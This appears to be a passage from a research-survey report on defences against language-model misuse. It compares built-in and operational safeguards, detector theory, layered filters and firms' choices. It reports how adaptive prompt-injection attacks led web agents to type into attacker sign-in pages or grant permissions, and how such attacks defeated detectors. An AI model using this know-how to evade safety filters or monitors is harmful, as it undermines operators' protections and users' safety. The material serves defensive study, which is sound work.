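A sandbox and CaMeL's checks both sit outside the model, but the model has usually had safety training too. Google surrounds Gemini with other protections, and Anthropic adds classifiers to models that already refuse some requests. Operators therefore seldom have to choose between the two kinds of defence, but they do have to decide which to improve next.

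### Practical differences

| | Integrated defence | Operational defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can install it | Anyone who can change the weights | Usually anyone who runs a service around the model |
| Time needed to change it | Hours to months of training | Minutes for a threshold, longer for a new classifier |
| What it can take into account | Whatever the model is processing | One message, a whole exchange, activations or an account's history, depending on the defence |
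| Which requests bear the cost | All of them, through lower accuracy, but often with no extra computing | All of them for the first check, and only flagged ones for later checks and blocks |
| Whether a customer can adjust it | Rarely | Sometimes, through settings or verified access |
| Whether it survives release of the weights | Yes, unless someone trains it away | No |

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 20 defences against misuse of language models. All seven that fine-tune the model require access to its weights, and none transfers to another model. Nine others filter text or add to the model's instructions. All nine work with different models, and eight need only the model's inputs and outputs.

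Changing a built-in defence can take a few hours, as with Meta-SecAlign, or a new training run, as with removing a subject from the pretraining data. New filters also take time, although Anthropic trained one for Fable 5 before the model's 18-day suspension ended.

A built-in defence can use only what reaches the model, which for an image classifier doesn't include an account's earlier queries. An account monitor records those queries but has no access to the activations that a probe reads.

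Built-in and added defences also harm different users. An adversarially trained classifier makes more mistakes on everyone's inputs, even when nobody is attacking. A filter mostly harms the people it blocks, who are often the same people, such as security analysts.

Removing a filter may help a customer little if the model itself still refuses, as happened with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. A defence built into the model stays in place when the weights are released, but it may then protect less well because attackers can study it, as in the adaptive test of Meta-SecAlign.

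### Delay and protection

Xu, Hu and colleagues measured what five defences add to a request. CircuitBreaker is integrated, and the other four are operational. The last two columns show the share of otherwise successful attacks that each defence stopped on two small models, averaged over 13 published attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra seconds | Attacks stopped, Mistral | Attacks stopped, Llama |
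|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model against harmful requests | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 71% | 77% |
| LlamaGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.82 | 69% | 58% |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 87 | 0 | 1.36 | 31% | 91% |
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies activations before the model answers | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.23 | 88% | 92% |
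| Aligner | Has a second model rewrite the answer | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.68 | 45% | 39% |

The survey's text gives token counts of fewer than 50 for SelfReminder and often more than 4,000 for Aligner, but these counts are uncertain.

CircuitBreaker uses no extra tokens or memory, so its 0.21-second delay may just be variation between runs. The developer does the extra computation during training instead. Hidden State Guard is slower because it needs an extra pass through a model, whereas Anthropic's probe reads activations that Claude has already calculated.

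If a cascade sent only 5% of requests to Aligner, Aligner's average delay across all requests would fall to about 1.5 seconds, but each person whose request reached it would still wait half a minute.

SelfReminder's results differ most between the two models. Xu and colleagues think this is because Mistral has weaker safety training, so the reminder has less to reinforce. If so, this operational defence works well only when the model also has a good integrated defence.

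They also report that SelfReminder, LlamaGuard and Hidden State Guard caused little or no loss on harmless mathematics and logic problems. But these problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. In the survey by Mia and colleagues, the same kind of reminder did increase over-refusal in Llama.

### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting evasion attacks is much closer in difficulty to robust classification than it looks. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that someone has altered an image, not work out what the original showed.

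In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is reliable for an image x, for changes up to size ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x itself the correct label.
- For every altered version within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything.

Now suppose an attacker changes x into x′, and the change is no larger than ε/2. Tramèr builds a classifier from the detector as follows:

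1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

The search must have something to find, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input u instead, but u cannot be far from x:

distance(x, u) ≤ distance(x, x′) + distance(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

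The detector never accepts and mislabels an input within ε of x, so the label of u is correct even though the original image is never identified. A detector that is reliable for changes up to 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust to changes up to 4/255, on at least as large a share of images.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. A code that can detect any two errors in a message can correct any single error by decoding to the nearest valid message.

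The search is the difficult part. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each, so there are about 10^2931 possible images. A program could follow gradients instead of trying every image, but with a neural network it might miss an acceptable one. Tramèr therefore doesn't offer the classifier as a practical defence.

The proof also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector for changes up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of it. It may reject more ordinary images, since its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

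### What this means for detection claims

A classifier that is too slow to use is still relevant because it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. If so, even a slow classifier with much higher robust accuracy than the best existing one would be a major advance.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied such an advance. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy against changes with a total size of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector's developers claimed good results on MNIST for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Changes that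 large could often turn one digit into another.

Tramèr accepts that such claims could be true but thinks it more likely that the tests were too weak. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them. Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at up to 8/255.

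The limits that Tsipras and colleagues derived for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in classifiers also apply to detectors, if the attacker can make changes twice as large. Tramèr writes "half" instead of "twice", which appears to be a slip.

Detection therefore doesn't avoid the hard problem, at least for small changes to a single input. It may handle changes about twice as large, which could still be useful, and an operator can add it without retraining the model. The same applies to a probe, because the activations it reads depend on the same input.

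The proof requires a measure of distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of adjoining pixels a sticker covers is not such a measure, so the theorem does not apply to stickers measured that way.

The proof also doesn't cover account histories, because its definitions deal with one input at a time. A monitor might accept an image from one customer and reject the same image from another who had just sent 300 near-copies. The classifier in the proof has only the altered image, so it could not use the monitor's decisions to find the original label. Noticing a long series of trials can therefore be much easier than classifying any one of the images correctly. Such monitoring doesn't help against an attacker who prepares the image on a separate copy of the model and submits it once.

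### Results under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that most of the published defences they tested, both integrated and operational, failed against adaptive attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested newer defences on two agents that use websites, one that read a page's code as well as a screenshot and one that had only the screenshot.

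An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the attacker's sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights, and could make up to ten attempts on each page. The table gives average attack success rates for each class of defence.

| Defence | Code and screenshot, fixed attack | Code and screenshot, adaptive attack | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Screenshot only, adaptive attack |
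|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | not tested | 92% | not tested |
| Guard that checks each action against the user's task | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| Detectors of hostile content | 77% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Warnings or examples in the prompt | 91% | 96% | 82% | 92% |

Some adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the fixed attack did against undefended ones. This doesn't show that the defences helped the attacker, because the undefended agents weren't tested against adaptive attacks.

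The action guard did best on average, though the table includes only one such guard. It raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the first agent and 5 of 60 with the second. The detectors raised none, but most of them hardly reduced the attacks. One detector held the success rates of fixed attacks to 16% and 24%, but adaptive attacks raised them to 81% and 78%.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 77% for the first agent and 39% for the second. They do not report how the retrained detector performed against an adaptive attacker.

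Changing the model inside the agent didn't help much. Pages prepared against one model succeeded, on average, 84% to 95% of the time against two others with the same defences. All the defences in this test were operational, so the results don't show whether integrated ones would have done better. The models were also fairly small.

### The arithmetic of layers

If every defence can fail, it seems natural to use several. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack has to get past all three. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

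0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and all miss the same ones, 10% still get through, and the second and third filters add nothing. Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining them. In the table, each filter misses 10% of attacks overall. A certain share of attacks gets past all three for the same reason, and the filters' other misses are independent.

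| Attacks that all three miss for the same reason | Total share that gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

False positives add up if any one filter can block a request. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, three independent filters together block 1 − 0.995³, or 1.49%. The total would be 1.5% if they never blocked the same harmless request, and 0.5% if they always did. A service with 10 million harmless requests a day could block about 100,000 more of them with three filters than with one. Blocking only the requests that at least two filters flag would reduce this number, but would let more attacks through.

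Attackers look for inputs that all the filters miss, so an operator shouldn't assume that the filters fail independently. Three filters trained from the same model on the same examples are likely to share weaknesses. Different kinds of defence may share fewer, which would explain why Anthropic's probe and classifier worked better together than alone.

The results from Xu, Hu and colleagues give some support to this idea. On Llama, LlamaGuard stopped none of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded in two of the attacks, while CircuitBreaker stopped 76% and 90% of them. In another attack, LlamaGuard stopped 93% and CircuitBreaker only 29%. But in one attack, none of the five defences stopped more than 65% on either model. Xu, Hu and colleagues did not test combinations, which they list as an open problem.

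Layers can also give an account monitor more time to act. Suppose an operator suspends an account after ten blocked requests. With one filter that misses 10% of attacks, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding before the suspension. With three independent filters that each miss 10%, the chance is about 1%, but it rises to about 10% if a shared weakness lets 1% of attacks past all three. An honest customer who has 1.5% of requests wrongly blocked would also reach ten blocks after about 670 requests, so the operator would have to consider the share of an account's requests that are blocked as well as the number.

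### Should most firms rely on operational measures?

Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies not build robust models yet. They argue that the extra training and lost accuracy are usually worse than the attacks, and that changes to the system around the model can reduce the risk with fewer drawbacks. They cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

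Their case rests partly on a judgement of which attacks an average company should expect.

| Attack | Attacker with little or partial knowledge | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or recovering its training data | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |

An attack is "solvable" if other techniques can deal with it well enough. It is "impractical" if the attacker would need so much information that there would probably be an easier way to do the same harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans could probably just change the patient's record.

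Raff and colleagues suggest operational measures that include requiring a credit card or access key, signing each training example together with its label, and auditing predictions. A translation service could also look into a customer who seems to live in France but never translates to or from French. The researchers admit that such measures can inconvenience users and make more work for the operator.

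The theorem about detectors strengthens Raff and colleagues' case in one way, because most of the measures they favour make access harder or use other information, rather than trying to recognise an altered input from the input alone. The incidents they review also support their case. In one, criminals got past a face-recognition check used by a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues say the office could have registered people in person and issued cryptographic keys, which would have been safer than any face-recognition model.

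Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can run on their own machines. Researchers found a way to get malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus product with a machine-learning detector. Anyone could install the product and study it without account monitoring or a limit on queries, so Raff and colleagues say robust machine learning was one of the few options left. They also advise considering it for governments, banks, companies that supply models to others, and firms whose models or training data have already been stolen.

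This exception covers more companies than it may seem to. An attacker can also download a language model with public weights, and with it at least part of a product built on that model. An attack with nearly full knowledge of the model is quite practical against these companies.

Raff and colleagues also seem too confident about poisoning. They put its probability near zero, partly because they expect an attacker to need a lot of data. Souly and colleagues later needed only 250 documents to poison a model, and Carlini and colleagues had already shown how cheaply an outsider could control part of a web dataset. These findings matter less to a firm that trains only on its own records. They also don't support using adversarial training, which protects against altered inputs rather than poisoned data.

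They also doubt that copying a model is worthwhile, because the copy will be no better than the original and will always be behind it. Anthropic's allegations suggest that some competitors disagree. A slightly worse model could still be attractive if it were much cheaper to make.

Another weakness is that their calculation includes the accuracy lost by a robust model but not the harm done by operational measures. Suppose a filter and a robust model stop the same share of attacks, but the filter blocks 0.5% of honest requests and the robust model loses 7.6 points of accuracy, the average for CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. The filter then does less harm unless a wrongful block is more than about 15 times as bad as an ordinary error. A stricter filter could easily change this result. Language models can also lose much less accuracy, as most of the agents trained with Meta-SecAlign did.

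Their table leaves out misuse and prompt injection. Requiring a credit card does not protect an agent from a hostile email, but other operational measures, such as limiting the agent's tools, can help. The general preference may therefore still be right for agents, even though many of the specific measures do not suit them. A company that rents its model has little choice anyway, except to pick a provider whose model already has good integrated defences.

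The recommendation is most convincing for a company that runs an ordinary classifier on its own servers and knows its customers. Even there, Raff and colleagues say robustness belongs in the long-term plan, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route as the company closes the easier ones.
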